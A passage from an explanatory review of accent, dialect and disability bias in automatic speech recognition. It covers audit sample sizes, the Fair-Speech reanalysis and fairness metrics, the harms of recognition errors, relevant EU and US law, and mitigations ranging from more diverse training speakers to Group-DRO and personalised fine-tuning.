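where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap. With a standard deviation of 15 points, they estimate that about 35 speakers per group are enough to detect a gap of 10 points 80% of the time. A gap of 5 points needs four times as many, about 140. McGuire's comparison of first languages had four per group.

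Interactions are even harder to detect if each person uses only one device. By the same reasoning, finding the 6-point interaction in the invented table would take about 200 people in each cell, or nearly 800 in total. Recording everyone on both devices at once cancels out most of the variation between voices. If the effect of switching devices has a standard deviation of 5 points between speakers, about a dozen people per accent would be enough. Simultaneous recording may therefore be the least laborious way to find out whether poor equipment hurts some accents more than others.

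An audit can learn little from small groups of speakers, as Uehara's speaking-assessment study from August 2026 shows. It compared an automatic fluency score, based mainly on speech timing, with the average human rating within each first-language group. The correlation was .94 for 19 Thai speakers and .40 for 20 Taiwanese speakers. That gap is large, but the 95% interval for the Taiwanese group ran from −.16 to .85 and overlapped with every other group's. The four smallest groups gave no stable estimate. Uehara rightly did not conclude that the score was either fair or unfair.

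A standard approximation shows why. For a correlation of .6 from ten speakers, the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.6)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{10-3}}\right)$$

or about −.05 to .89. The true relationship could be absent or very strong. With 100 speakers, the interval would be .46 to .71. And even a precise correlation would miss a constant penalty.

*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one model's error rate peaked for speakers aged 45 to 59. But that group contained five people, and none of the differences between age groups in that dataset was statistically significant.

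### The Fair-Speech reanalysis

Veliche and colleagues reported large differences between groups in Fair-Speech, some of them odd. The table gives their WERs for Whisper large-v2. The last column shows results from May 2026 by Herron and colleagues, who compared people who differed in one trait but matched on the others. They used a smaller Whisper model and two other recognisers.

| Trait | Higher WER | Lower WER | After matching |
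|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men, 7.9% | Women, 3.9% | No consistent gap |
| Age | 31–45, 7.5% | 46–65, 3.7% | No consistent gap |
| First language | English, 6.1% | Other, 3.8% | No consistent gap |
| Ethnicity | Black, 9.5% | White, 4.0% | Gap remains |

Voices change little in middle age, so age does not obviously explain why the recogniser made twice as many errors for people aged 31 to 45 as for people slightly older. The gap suggests that the groups also differ in something other than age. Auditors can routinely check for such differences by comparing groups that should have similar error rates.

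The result for first language came from a similar imbalance. Herron and colleagues matched speakers only on ethnicity for this trait, because too few people shared every other label. Black native English speakers had higher error rates than every other group on all three recognisers, which had raised the average error rate for native speakers as a whole.

To explain the gender gap, Veliche and colleagues had cited research showing that women tend to speak in a more standard way. Herron and colleagues point out that the men in the collection were much more likely to be Black than the women were. This difference in ethnicity can't explain the entire raw gap. Even if every Black speaker were a man, averaging the published WERs for each ethnicity, weighted by number of recordings, would give about 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women. That gap of 3.6 points is smaller than the actual gap of about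 4.1, and the collection does include Black women. A few speakers with extreme error rates may account for some of the rest. Some had an average WER above 100%, and Herron and colleagues removed such outliers.

The evidence that some gaps disappeared is also weaker than the evidence for the one that remained. With 593 people in 146 combinations of traits, the average combination has about four members, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate difference between men and women. The difference between Black and white speakers was large and consistent enough to detect anyway. It also remained when Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for SNR, though neither analysis accounted for the phone or for echo.

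Matching on everything can mislead researchers who are looking for the combination of characteristics that a tool serves worst. For Whisper, this was a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians overall did much better than Black speakers. The whole collection has 22 people in its Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander category. Herron and colleagues warn that such extreme results are especially likely to be wrong.

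### Bias measures that disagree

Even with perfect data, auditors can rank the same systems differently depending on how they summarise the gaps. Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, combine accuracy and fairness in one number for a public leaderboard, which tests recognisers on a tenth of Fair-Speech. They use a regression to estimate each group's WER, then convert it to a score from 0 to 100:

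$$\text{score}_g=100\left(1-\frac{\text{WER}_g-\text{WER}_{\min}}{\text{WER}_{\max}-\text{WER}_{\min}}\right)$$

The best-served group always gets 100 and the worst-served gets 0. With two groups of equal size, the average is 50 whether their WERs are 5% and 6% or 5% and 50%. The size of the gap affects the score only through a significance test. If the p-value is below .05, the leaderboard multiplies the average by $p/0.05$, so at $p=.001$ a score of 50 becomes 1. A larger test set usually gives a smaller p-value for the same gap, so collecting more data could make an unchanged system look less fair.

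The final score is $10\log_{10}(\text{fairness}/\text{WER})$. Halving the WER adds 3 points, and so does doubling the fairness score.

| Model | WER | Fairness score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, medium | 6% | 56.6 | 29.4 |
| Whisper, smallest | 24% | 64.8 | 24.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 43% | 48.6 | 20.5 |
| HuBERT, large | 40% | 42.9 | 20.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 48% | 45.9 | 19.8 |

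The smallest Whisper model has the best fairness score of the five, but it makes four times as many errors as the medium one. The medium model ranks first on the final score because its WER is so much lower. Between the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the less accurate model ranks higher because of its fairness score. That is a weak reason to prefer it, given how the fairness score is built.

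*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) compares simpler measures on five Dutch recognisers. The speakers were native children, native teenagers, non-native teenagers, non-native adults and older adults, all talking to a machine. The table shows the average WER over these groups and three measures of bias. The "standard" group is native adults from another collection.

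| Recogniser | Average WER | Gap to best-served group | Same gap, relative | Gap to standard group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adult speech | 49.2% | 13.2 points | 34% | 25.5 points |
| Same, with varied speed | 45.8% | 16.1 points | 49% | 24.0 points |
| Same, with varied speed and altered frequencies | 41.4% | 18.7 points | 71% | 21.5 points |
| Whisper, small | 55.7% | 18.9 points | 46% | 1.6 points |
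| Whisper, small, fine-tuned on adult speech | 48.6% | 13.7 points | 37% | 25.9 points |

Whisper's small version is the most biased of the five systems by its gap to the best-served group and the least biased by its gap to the standard group. Patel and colleagues recommend the relative gap to the best-served group, together with the median and spread of the error rates. By that relative gap, the recogniser trained with both kinds of altered speech is the most biased. Yet it has the lowest WER of the five for every group, so it is still the best choice among them for non-native adults. Its training helped native teenagers most, cutting their WER from 38.6% to 26.4%, while the WER of non-native adults fell only from 59.4% to 54.4%.

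Whisper's gap to the standard group is small because it performed poorly on that group, getting 54% of the words wrong. The comparison is also confounded again, because the standard speakers were having telephone conversations while everyone else was talking to a machine. Neither Whisper's 1.6-point gap nor the first recogniser's 25.5-point gap therefore measures the effect of the speakers alone.

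## Whom do the errors harm, and when is unequal accuracy unfair?

An audit can show that a tool makes twice as many errors for one group as for another, but not how those errors affect people. A wrong word in a shopping list takes a few seconds to fix, while a wrong mark in an admission test could delay an applicant by a year. Researchers have measured error rates far more often than their consequences. There is direct evidence for some harms, but others are only plausible consequences of the errors.

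### From the error to the person

Pronunciation apps flag some sounds that learners have pronounced correctly. These false corrections plausibly harm learners, particularly beginners who can't hear the difference themselves, but this is an inference. Researchers would have to record learners before and after such corrections to observe the harm.

The claim that scoring errors cause people to miss admission thresholds is also an inference. Lin and colleagues warn that the effect of first language on automated speaking scores could keep some groups below the marks they need for admission or a scholarship. Even a small penalty matters near a cut-off. If a group's true scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is one standard deviation above the group's average, 15.9% should pass. If the software takes 0.2 standard deviations off every score in the group, only 11.5% pass, and more than a quarter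 of those who should have passed fail. Speaking usually counts for only part of the total, so the real effect would be smaller.

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When a voice system failed to recognise them, 83% repeated what they had said. In the other three places besides Atlanta, where the questionnaire listed more options, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down. The survey had no comparison group, and most people sometimes repeat themselves to a voice assistant, so it shows that these speakers do extra work but not how much more they do than others.

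Estimates of the time spent correcting errors are rougher. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, call this extra time "temporal taxation". They assume that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to correct, and suggest that somebody with 20 voice interactions a day might lose 30 to 45 minutes daily, or over 180 hours a year. Reaching 180 hours takes 45 minutes a day, the top of that range, over 240 working days. They also use error rates from 2020, so the estimate is more useful as an illustration than as a description of current tools.

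*VoiceAlign* (2026) cites a study in which users spent 66% of their time correcting errors, but most such research dates from the early days of dictation. It also explains that correcting by voice can take so long because the software may type a command into the text as if it were dictation, and the user then has to undo that as well.

The evidence that disabled people give up these tools is mixed. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 adults who stutter and found that about 42% used no voice-based AI tools. The researchers link this to assistants that stop listening during a block or a long pause. That explanation is reasonable, but some of the non-users may never have wanted such a tool.

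In a user study for *StepWrite* (2025), a speech-driven writing tool, researchers watched several non-native speakers abandon Microsoft Word's voice commands even though they had printed instructions. In Liang and Wassink's survey, half the participants, including 20 of the 25 in Tucson, ticked "stop using technology" as a way of coping with failure. Liang and Wassink interpret this as abandonment, but someone who types a message instead of speaking it might tick the same box.

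Errors can also affect how people feel about their own speech. One participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Others blamed themselves even though they knew the software was at fault. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which a voice assistant's frequent errors lowered the self-esteem and mood of Black participants but not of white ones. If that result holds up, the same error rate could harm Black users more than white users.

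### Good teaching that the software missed

The clearest case of recognition errors distorting how people's work is judged comes from a US programme whose tutors teach ninth-grade maths online to groups of two to five pupils. Whisper transcribes what the tutors say, and a classifier counts their "talk moves", which are ways of getting pupils to think, such as asking them to explain their reasoning. Coaches use the counts to advise the tutors.

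In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) compared 18 Black and 16 white tutors. They matched 6,286 utterances from each group by length, signal-to-noise ratio, and the tutor's pronouns and graduation year (a proxy for age). Experts also labelled the talk moves of 13 tutors from each group, using human transcripts, so a tutor's accent could hardly influence the labels.

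| | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's match error rate | 31% | 24% |
| Utterances with a talk move, by experts' count | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Same, by classifier from human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Same, by classifier from Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The experts found more talk moves among the Black tutors. The classifier detected most of that difference when it used human transcripts, but almost none of it when it used Whisper's. With Whisper's transcripts, it counted 21% fewer talk moves for Black tutors and 11% fewer for white tutors than with the human transcripts. Wording doesn't seem to explain the gap in recognition. Whisper made more errors for Black tutors even on short phrases that both groups had said, and the Black tutors' sentences were slightly easier for GPT-2 to predict.

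The lead is less certain than the recognition gap. It was not statistically significant in the experts' count (p = 0.09), but it was when the classifier used human transcripts (p = 0.02). With 13 tutors per group, a few unusually good tutors could account for it. The classifier ignored the surrounding conversation, and a version that used more context might lose fewer talk moves.

Fine-tuning Whisper on about 8,000 other utterances from each group reduced the problem but did not remove it. On the labelled recordings, the word error rate (WER) fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 7. The odds that the classifier would mislabel an utterance were 50% higher for Black tutors before fine-tuning and 39% higher after it (p = 0.053). Ezema and colleagues kept the labelled utterances out of the training data, but apparently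 not the tutors who spoke them, so new tutors might benefit less. They don't report whether the Black tutors' lead in talk moves reappeared.

### Unequal service and disrespect

The simplest fairness argument is that accuracy is part of the service. Two people pay the same price for a phone, but one of them has to correct its dictation constantly. Lin and colleagues class this as an allocative harm, in which a system distributes something useful unequally between groups. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it extends to a person with a unique voice who belongs to no recognised group. But nearly every product suits some people better than others. Few people would call it unjust that cheap earphones fit some ears badly, so anyone making this argument has to explain why a gap in speech recognition is worse.

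Choi and Choi distinguish wrongful discrimination from the neutral sorting that every recogniser does when it matches sounds to words. They think sorting becomes wrongful when it shows disrespect by treating people as mere examples of a category instead of individuals of equal worth. Their example is a system with 95% accuracy for standard dialects and 70% for African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They argue that such a gap, if systematic and persistent, signals that some voices are less worthy of recognition. It also adds to the disadvantages of people whose speech others have long dismissed as uneducated, which the philosopher Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice. And because speech is part of a person's identity, having to change it is a greater burden than having to press a different button.

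This explains why a gap for AAVE speakers seems worse than an equal gap for people with a rare but prestigious accent. The claim that an error sends a message of disrespect is harder to defend, because a recogniser has no attitude towards anyone and its makers may not have known about the gap. Choi and Choi answer that disrespect doesn't require intent. They point to design choices, such as whose speech a company collects and whether it publishes results by group.

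On that reading, the charge of disrespect is strongest against a company that knows about a gap, could narrow it at reasonable cost and doesn't. Large companies can hardly claim not to know about the gap for AAVE speakers after the Stanford study of 2020, but a small developer with no recordings of a rare accent has a better excuse. Choi and Choi also don't say how large a gap has to be to count as disrespect, and their account gives no way to work it out. Few people would see disrespect in accuracies of 95% and 94%.

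Some users take failures as a message about whom the technology is for. A Navajo speaker in Tucson told Liang and Wassink about an automatic feeling of inferiority and the thought that "this is not something that was made for me". A participant from the Gulf Coast also thought that the technology wasn't built for everyone, but didn't dwell on it, reasoning that most things aren't inclusive. Both got a worse tool, so the argument from unequal service applies to both of them. If the wrong lay only in the message people receive, it would depend on who takes offence.

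### The trouble with "accented speech"

Linguists object to the way engineers describe the problem. Markl and Lai (2023), in *Everyone has an accent*, reviewed papers published between 2004 and 2022 at Interspeech, a major speech technology conference. A search for "accented" returned 94 papers, of which 37 were mainly about second-language speakers and 15 about first-language varieties. Some papers referred to "unaccented" speech, although to a linguist all speech has an accent. In 15 papers, listeners rated how accented a speaker was, usually on a scale that started at "no accent". One paper on Indian accents argued that employers needed to detect how heavy an accent was so they could assign staff to suitable jobs or train them to speak differently.

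Part of the objection is scientific. The label "foreign accent" covers both the Hindi and the Vietnamese speakers in McGuire's test, but recognisers made about five times as many errors when the Vietnamese speakers read aloud as when the Hindi speakers did. An average for "accented speech" is therefore a poor guide to how well recognisers work for either group.

The other part concerns who has to change. If the accent is the defect, the obvious remedy is to train the speaker, but if the recogniser's training data is defective, the remedy is to collect more speech. DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, borrow the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green's idea of a "communicative burden". Two people who want to understand each other share the effort, but with a recogniser the speaker has to make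 it. One of Liang and Wassink's participants puts on a "white voice" for Siri. Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, and said this worked but felt like a compromise.

Markl and Lai accept that a target pronunciation can help learners avoid misunderstandings and feel confident. They object to treating every difference from that target as an error, since a strong accent can be easy to understand. They also object to employers imposing targets. An app could address much of this criticism by asking learners who they want to speak with and correcting only pronunciations that those listeners would struggle to understand.

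### Two objections

Some people are harder for everyone to understand, and a speaking test that ignored this would be of little use. Ezema and colleagues accept this principle and define a scorer as biased if it gives different scores to people whom humans scored the same, but not if it reproduces a real difference.

Two of the criteria that Lin and colleagues set out make the point precisely. Demographic parity requires the same pass rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same pass rate among candidates who deserve to pass, and likewise among those who don't. Suppose that 60% of group A's candidates and 40% of group B's speak well enough for university. In both groups, the test passes 90% of the candidates who are good enough and 10% of those who aren't. The pass rates are then

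$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=58\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1=42\%$$

The test satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. To equalise the pass rates, the company would have to fail more good candidates from A or pass more weak ones from B. Unequal pass rates alone therefore don't prove that an exam is unfair.

This defence requires evidence that human listeners find the lower-scoring candidates harder to understand. A recogniser's errors are poor evidence of that, because they may only reflect its training data. The defence also depends on whether the test measures intelligibility or closeness to native speech. It can't justify an audio language model giving the same words a lower content mark when they are spoken in some accents. It also doesn't apply to dictation or captions, where the correct output is whatever the person said, however unusual their voice.

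Another objection is that human examiners are biased too, which is a good reason to compare software with real examiners instead of ideal ones. A candidate who meets a harsh examiner may get a milder one on appeal or at the next sitting, whereas a model applies its penalty every time. The software's advantage, provided someone checks it, is that a company can measure that penalty on thousands of recordings and correct it in a single update, which is impossible with a few hundred examiners.

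### Better than what?

A flawed tool may still be much better than none. For a person with a motor impairment, dictation is worthwhile if speaking and correcting take less time than typing. If $r$ and $t$ are the speeds of speaking and typing in words per second, and $C$ is the time in seconds needed to correct one error, dictation is faster when

$$\frac{1}{r}+\text{WER}\cdot C<\frac{1}{t}$$

Someone who dictates one word per second with a word error rate of 18%, about what the best services achieved for moderate dysarthria, needs 2.8 seconds per word if each correction takes 10 seconds. If they can type 40 words a minute, typing is faster, at 1.5 seconds per word. If they type only 5 words a minute, each word takes 12 seconds, so dictation is about four times as fast, and it remains faster until a correction takes about a minute. Withdrawing the tool because it works better for other people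 would leave the slower typist worse off.

Equal accuracy alone is a poor goal. Ezema and colleagues also trained the talk-move classifier on both human and Whisper transcripts. On Whisper's transcripts, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.52 for Black tutors and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for white tutors. The gap nearly disappeared, mainly because the classifier got worse for white tutors.

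It is fair to defend a speech tool as "better than nothing" only when people would otherwise have nothing. If a broadcaster replaces human captioners, or a bank replaces its keypad menu with a voice menu, the new system has to be compared with what people had before. DiChristofano and colleagues warn that devices controlled only by voice could create a new disability, much as printing did for people who can't read print.

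The stakes matter as much as the alternative. A learner who chose a practice app can ignore a false correction or delete the app, but an applicant can't ignore the same scorer in a test that a university requires. In the tutoring programme, only coaches saw the feedback and they used it to help tutors improve, so Ezema and colleagues judged the immediate harm limited. If the organisation had used the same counts to decide whom to rehire, Black tutors could have lost credit for better teaching. Some users, such as deaf people reading captions, often can't check the output. A gap in accuracy is hardest to defend when the people affected can neither avoid the tool nor check its output, and its maker could narrow the gap at reasonable cost.

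### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act also regulates tools according to how they are used. It places special duties on "high-risk" systems. Its third annex, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes in this category systems meant to determine admission to education or to "evaluate learning outcomes". The European Commission's examples indicate that a system is high-risk if it grades work that counts towards a final evaluation, or if teachers use its reports to decide grades. A pronunciation tool whose feedback only students use appears to fall outside the category, as does a language app that leads to no credential.

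The same pronunciation scorer could therefore be exempt in a practice app and high-risk once a school uses its marks. The examples do not include commercial speaking tests, but one that produces a certificate for university admission probably counts as high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no maximum gap in error rates. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays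 in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

The regulation also makes some audits easier. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The maker of a practice app could therefore check its error rates by ethnicity or disability where strictly necessary, but it doesn't have to.

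Disability law mostly requires access or an alternative, not a particular level of accuracy. The European Accessibility Act, Directive 2019/882, has applied since 28 June 2025 to products such as consumer computers and smartphones. A covered product that uses speech must also give people another way to communicate with it and control it. This protects people from being locked out when speech recognition fails for them, but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to improve the recognition.

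In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff unless this would cause undue hardship. If a deaf employee can't follow meetings with automatic captions, the employer may have to pay for a human captioner. Choi and Choi criticise the law because the individual usually has to ask for an accommodation. They think speech software should accommodate different voices from the start, just as buildings should be accessible to wheelchair users.

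The ADA also covers private exams for university admission and professional licences. The Justice Department's regulations require the results to reflect the ability the exam is meant to measure, not a candidate's impaired speaking skills, unless the exam is meant to measure those skills. A maths exam with spoken answers would have to allow for dysarthria. An English speaking test is a harder case, because the testing company would have to say whether it measures command of the language or clarity of speech.

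## What reduces the gaps, and by how much?

The most direct way to make a recogniser more accurate for a group whose speech it transcribes poorly is to train it on more of that group's speech. In the maths tutoring programme, fine-tuning Whisper on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors cut the gap between the two groups from 12 percentage points to 7. But recordings with accurate transcripts are expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whom to record.

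### More speakers or more accents?

Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, using small amounts of training data in three languages. They fine-tuned a multilingual model from Meta on speakers who shared one accent, then tested it on accents missing from the training data. For English, they trained the model on Americans reading audiobooks and tested it on learners from six first-language backgrounds.

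The table gives the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Within each language, every row uses the same total amount of training audio, which is five hours each for English and Spanish and two and a half for Mandarin.

| Speakers in the training data | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 7.8% | 60.3% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 7.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 15.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% |

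Errors fell as the number of speakers rose, even though each person recorded less. The English gains had nearly levelled off by 15 speakers. With a single American speaker, the error rate on learners' English stayed at around 20%, even with 40 hours of recordings. Twenty minutes from each of 15 people was therefore more useful for unfamiliar accents. This is probably because a model trained on one voice can't separate the features of the sounds from those of the speaker.

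The researchers then kept the hours and the number of speakers fixed and replaced a few speakers with people who had other accents. This helped very little. In English, the most varied training set had 16 Americans and one speaker each of Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand English, while the test speakers were all learners. Training on a New Zealander's vowels is unlikely to help a model recognize the final consonants that Vietnamese speakers weaken.

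Despite this finding, a company may still need to record Vietnamese speakers to serve them well. Yong and colleagues used models trained on the test accents as the upper limit for their comparison. Their English test set also had only six speakers, one for each first language. The safest conclusion is that, once a company has chosen a group, it will probably get more for its money by recording 40 people for half an hour each than five people for four hours each.

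### Simulated rooms, microphones and voices

Engineers can also turn each recording into many. To simulate a room, they combine a clean recording $x$ with the room's echo pattern $h$ and add noise $n$ at a chosen loudness $g$:

$$y(t)=\sum_{k} h(k)\,x(t-k)+g\,n(t)$$

The echo pattern is what a microphone would pick up after a sharp click. An engineer can measure it by playing a test sound in a real kitchen. A similar filter imitates a particular microphone, and removing everything above 4,000 hertz imitates an old Bluetooth headset. The words don't change, so the original transcript is still correct for every copy.

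An altered copy of a recording also keeps the original's human mark when used to train a pronunciation scorer. If the training data include an answer marked 4 both as recorded and as it would sound through a cheap laptop, the laptop's sound no longer predicts a lower mark. The alteration has to be moderate, because if added noise completely covers a "th", the copy contains no evidence for the mark on that sound, and training on it teaches the scorer to guess.

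Voices are harder to simulate than room acoustics. Playing a recording slightly faster or shifting its frequencies imitates a different speaker, but if an accent is missing from the recordings, these changes don't add its vowels or rhythm. In the Dutch comparison by Patel and colleagues, the two changes together lowered the word error rate (WER) for every group but widened the relative gap between groups.

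Synthetic speech can be matched more closely to a particular voice. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) describes a recogniser for a Hungarian university teacher who had survived a stroke. The researchers had less than an hour of his transcribed speech, so they used a personalised synthetic voice to help train the recogniser. They also had 13 hours of his lectures from before the stroke, and 195 sentences he had read both before and after it. Few people have such an archive when they fall ill, although the researchers expect social media to make such archives more common.

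### Giving the worst-served group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which favours large groups. A method called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group-DRO) minimises the error of the worst-served group instead:

$$L_{\text{worst}}=\max_{g} L_g$$

If the small group already has the highest error, a change that increases its error raises the maximum across groups, so training avoids that change however much the majority would gain.

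Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, combined the two goals. They fine-tuned Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a speech model from Meta, on conversations in 26 accents of English, using the objective

$$L = L_{\text{average}}+L_{\text{worst}}+0.06\,L_{\text{SD}}+0.01\,L_{\text{IRM}}$$

The last two terms, spectral decoupling (SD) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), have small weights. SD penalises very large output scores, which discourages the model from relying on one easy cue. IRM penalises features that work well in some groups or recording conditions but not in others. Despite the paper's title, the model receives no written prompt.

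Each cell in the table shows the average WER, followed by the gap in percentage points between the best-served and worst-served accents.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group-DRO alone | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, large | 26.7% / 30.1 | 33.3% / 37.6 | 24.1% / 30.8 |
| Whisper, medium | 31.8% / 47.6 | 38.2% / 48.3 | 28.2% / 35.3 |
| Whisper, small | 32.9% / 39.4 | 38.3% / 41.9 | 30.3% / 45.1 |
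| Whisper, base | 38.7% / 47.9 | 44.3% / 43.0 | 33.7% / 59.8 |
| Whisper, tiny | 48.9% / 54.1 | 51.4% / 56.9 | 41.0% / 57.8 |
| SeamlessM4T, large | 29.4% / 43.3 | 28.1% / 36.0 | 27.1% / 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T, medium | 40.5% / 50.8 | 26.8% / 38.2 | 29.0% / 29.0 |

The combined objective gave a lower average WER than ordinary fine-tuning for all seven models, but it narrowed the gap for only three. Swain and colleagues write that it lowered error rates for every accent on Whisper. If so, the gap widened slightly for the large version because the best-served accent improved a little more than the worst-served one. Most users would accept that result, although the method is meant to reduce disparity.

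Group-DRO on its own made every Whisper model less accurate on average and widened the gap for four of the five. This may be because the worst-served group has the highest error due to noisy or scarce recordings, so training would focus on errors that it can't reduce. For SeamlessM4T, Group-DRO reduced both the average error and the gap, so its effect depends on the model too.

The largest gain came from fine-tuning of any kind. The untuned large version of Whisper had an average WER of 58.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this by 31.6 points, and the extra terms cut it by another 2.6. The 31.6-point gain may be inflated, because inserted words probably made up a large share of the untuned model's errors. Its gap between groups was 114 points, which is possible only if at least one group's WER was above 100%.

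The gaps also depend on very few people. The collection has 40 hours of two-person conversations lasting 20 to 60 minutes, so it has at most about 240 speakers, or nine per accent on average, before dividing them between training and testing. A change of a few points in the gap could come from one or two speakers.

### Why removing the accent doesn't work

If a model treats accents differently, it might seem sensible to delete whatever it has stored about accent. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tried this on wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that represents each slice of speech as a list of 768 numbers. He looked for the eight directions in that space that best identified a speaker's accent, then halved the part of each representation $e$ that lay along them:

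$$e' = e-0.5\,UU^{\top}e$$

Here the columns of $U$ are the eight directions. On 700 recordings in seven accents, the average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents rose from 21.3 points to 21.7. WER rose most for Welsh speakers, by 0.7 points, and fell by 0.1 points for US speakers.

Parekh's explanation is that the directions that separate accents also separate speech sounds. The vowel in a Southern US "bait", for example, helps to identify the accent, but the recogniser also needs it to tell "bait" from "bite". Weakening that cue makes the words harder to distinguish, which most harms recognition for speakers whose words the model could already barely tell apart.

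The explanation is plausible, but the measured harm is tiny: at about ten words per recording, a rise of 0.3 points is roughly 20 extra errors in 7,000 words. Parekh doesn't report what happens after weakening eight random directions, which might do similar damage. He also didn't control for recording conditions, so some of the "accent" directions may reflect differences between microphones rather than accents. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of removal didn't help, but only weak evidence that it increases errors.

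An older approach removes information about accent during training rather than from a finished model. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* (2018), a second network tries to identify the accent from the recogniser's internal features, and the recogniser is trained to make that harder. Because it is still being trained, the recogniser can learn other ways to tell words apart, which a finished model can't do. The study reported better recognition of accented speech without a loss on standard speech. The method was meant for cases where developers know the accent in each recording but lack transcripts. With transcripts, they could train on the accented speech directly.

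### A model for one voice

People with the same accent share speech patterns, but two people with severe dysarthria may have few in common, so developers can fine-tune a separate model for each person. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with training on other people's impaired speech. They used the small version of Whisper and speech from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS.

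| Training | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 70.9% |
| Other speakers with dysarthria | 49.3% |
| The speaker's own recordings | 36.5% |
| Other speakers first, then the speaker's own | 36.5% |
| Same, using the best of seven models for each speaker | 32.6% |

The study's headline result, a fall from 71% to 32%, comes from the last row. For each person, the researchers built seven versions of the two-step model and chose the one with the lowest WER. On average across all seven versions, the two-step method was no better than training on the person's own recordings alone.

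The two-step method's advantage may be that it needs fewer recordings. With 128 from the speaker, it reached 36.4%, while training on the speaker alone needed 256 to reach 37.0%. But 36.4% is slightly better than the seven-model average with all the recordings, so this comparison may also depend on picking the best model. The recordings were short, and the whole collection averages about 16 minutes per person.

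Training the model on each speaker's own speech helped most where the released model had failed. One speaker's WER fell from 149% to 59% and another's from 99% to 43%, while the speaker with the mildest impairment went from 7.1% to 6.6%. Two of the eight speakers still had a WER above 50% after this training. Nearly all the benefit came from adjusting the part of Whisper that processes sound. Adjusting only the part that writes the text left the average WER at 54%, as one would expect for a condition that affects muscles rather than word choice.

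These speakers' training and test recordings came from the same collection, so a personal model may also have adapted to the room and equipment. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, partly addressed this by recording their test sentences on a different day. Condado, a researcher who has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, built the system for himself. He wrote 765 passages in Portuguese and used a webcam in his office to record himself reading them, which produced 3 hours and 22 minutes of speech. Lobo then wrote 100 test sentences without having seen those passages.

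Fine-tuning lowered the WER on those sentences from 49% to 17% with Whisper's medium version and from 30% to 12% with its large version. Condado did this on a desktop Mac with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the model's original weights $W$ alone and trains a small correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a square matrix with 1,280 rows, his setting trained about 20,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million. That saves memory and reduces the risk that the model simply memorises a few hours of speech.

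Condado now uses the model through a phone app. He presses a button and speaks, and the app sends the sound to his own computer, which returns the text for the phone to read aloud. On a local network this takes 1.85 seconds on average. No recording goes to an outside company, which matters because a voice can reveal a medical condition. He has used the app to order coffee and to explain research ideas, though he and Lobo have not yet measured its accuracy in conversation. They published their code and instructions, but someone who lacks his programming experience or a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory would probably need help.

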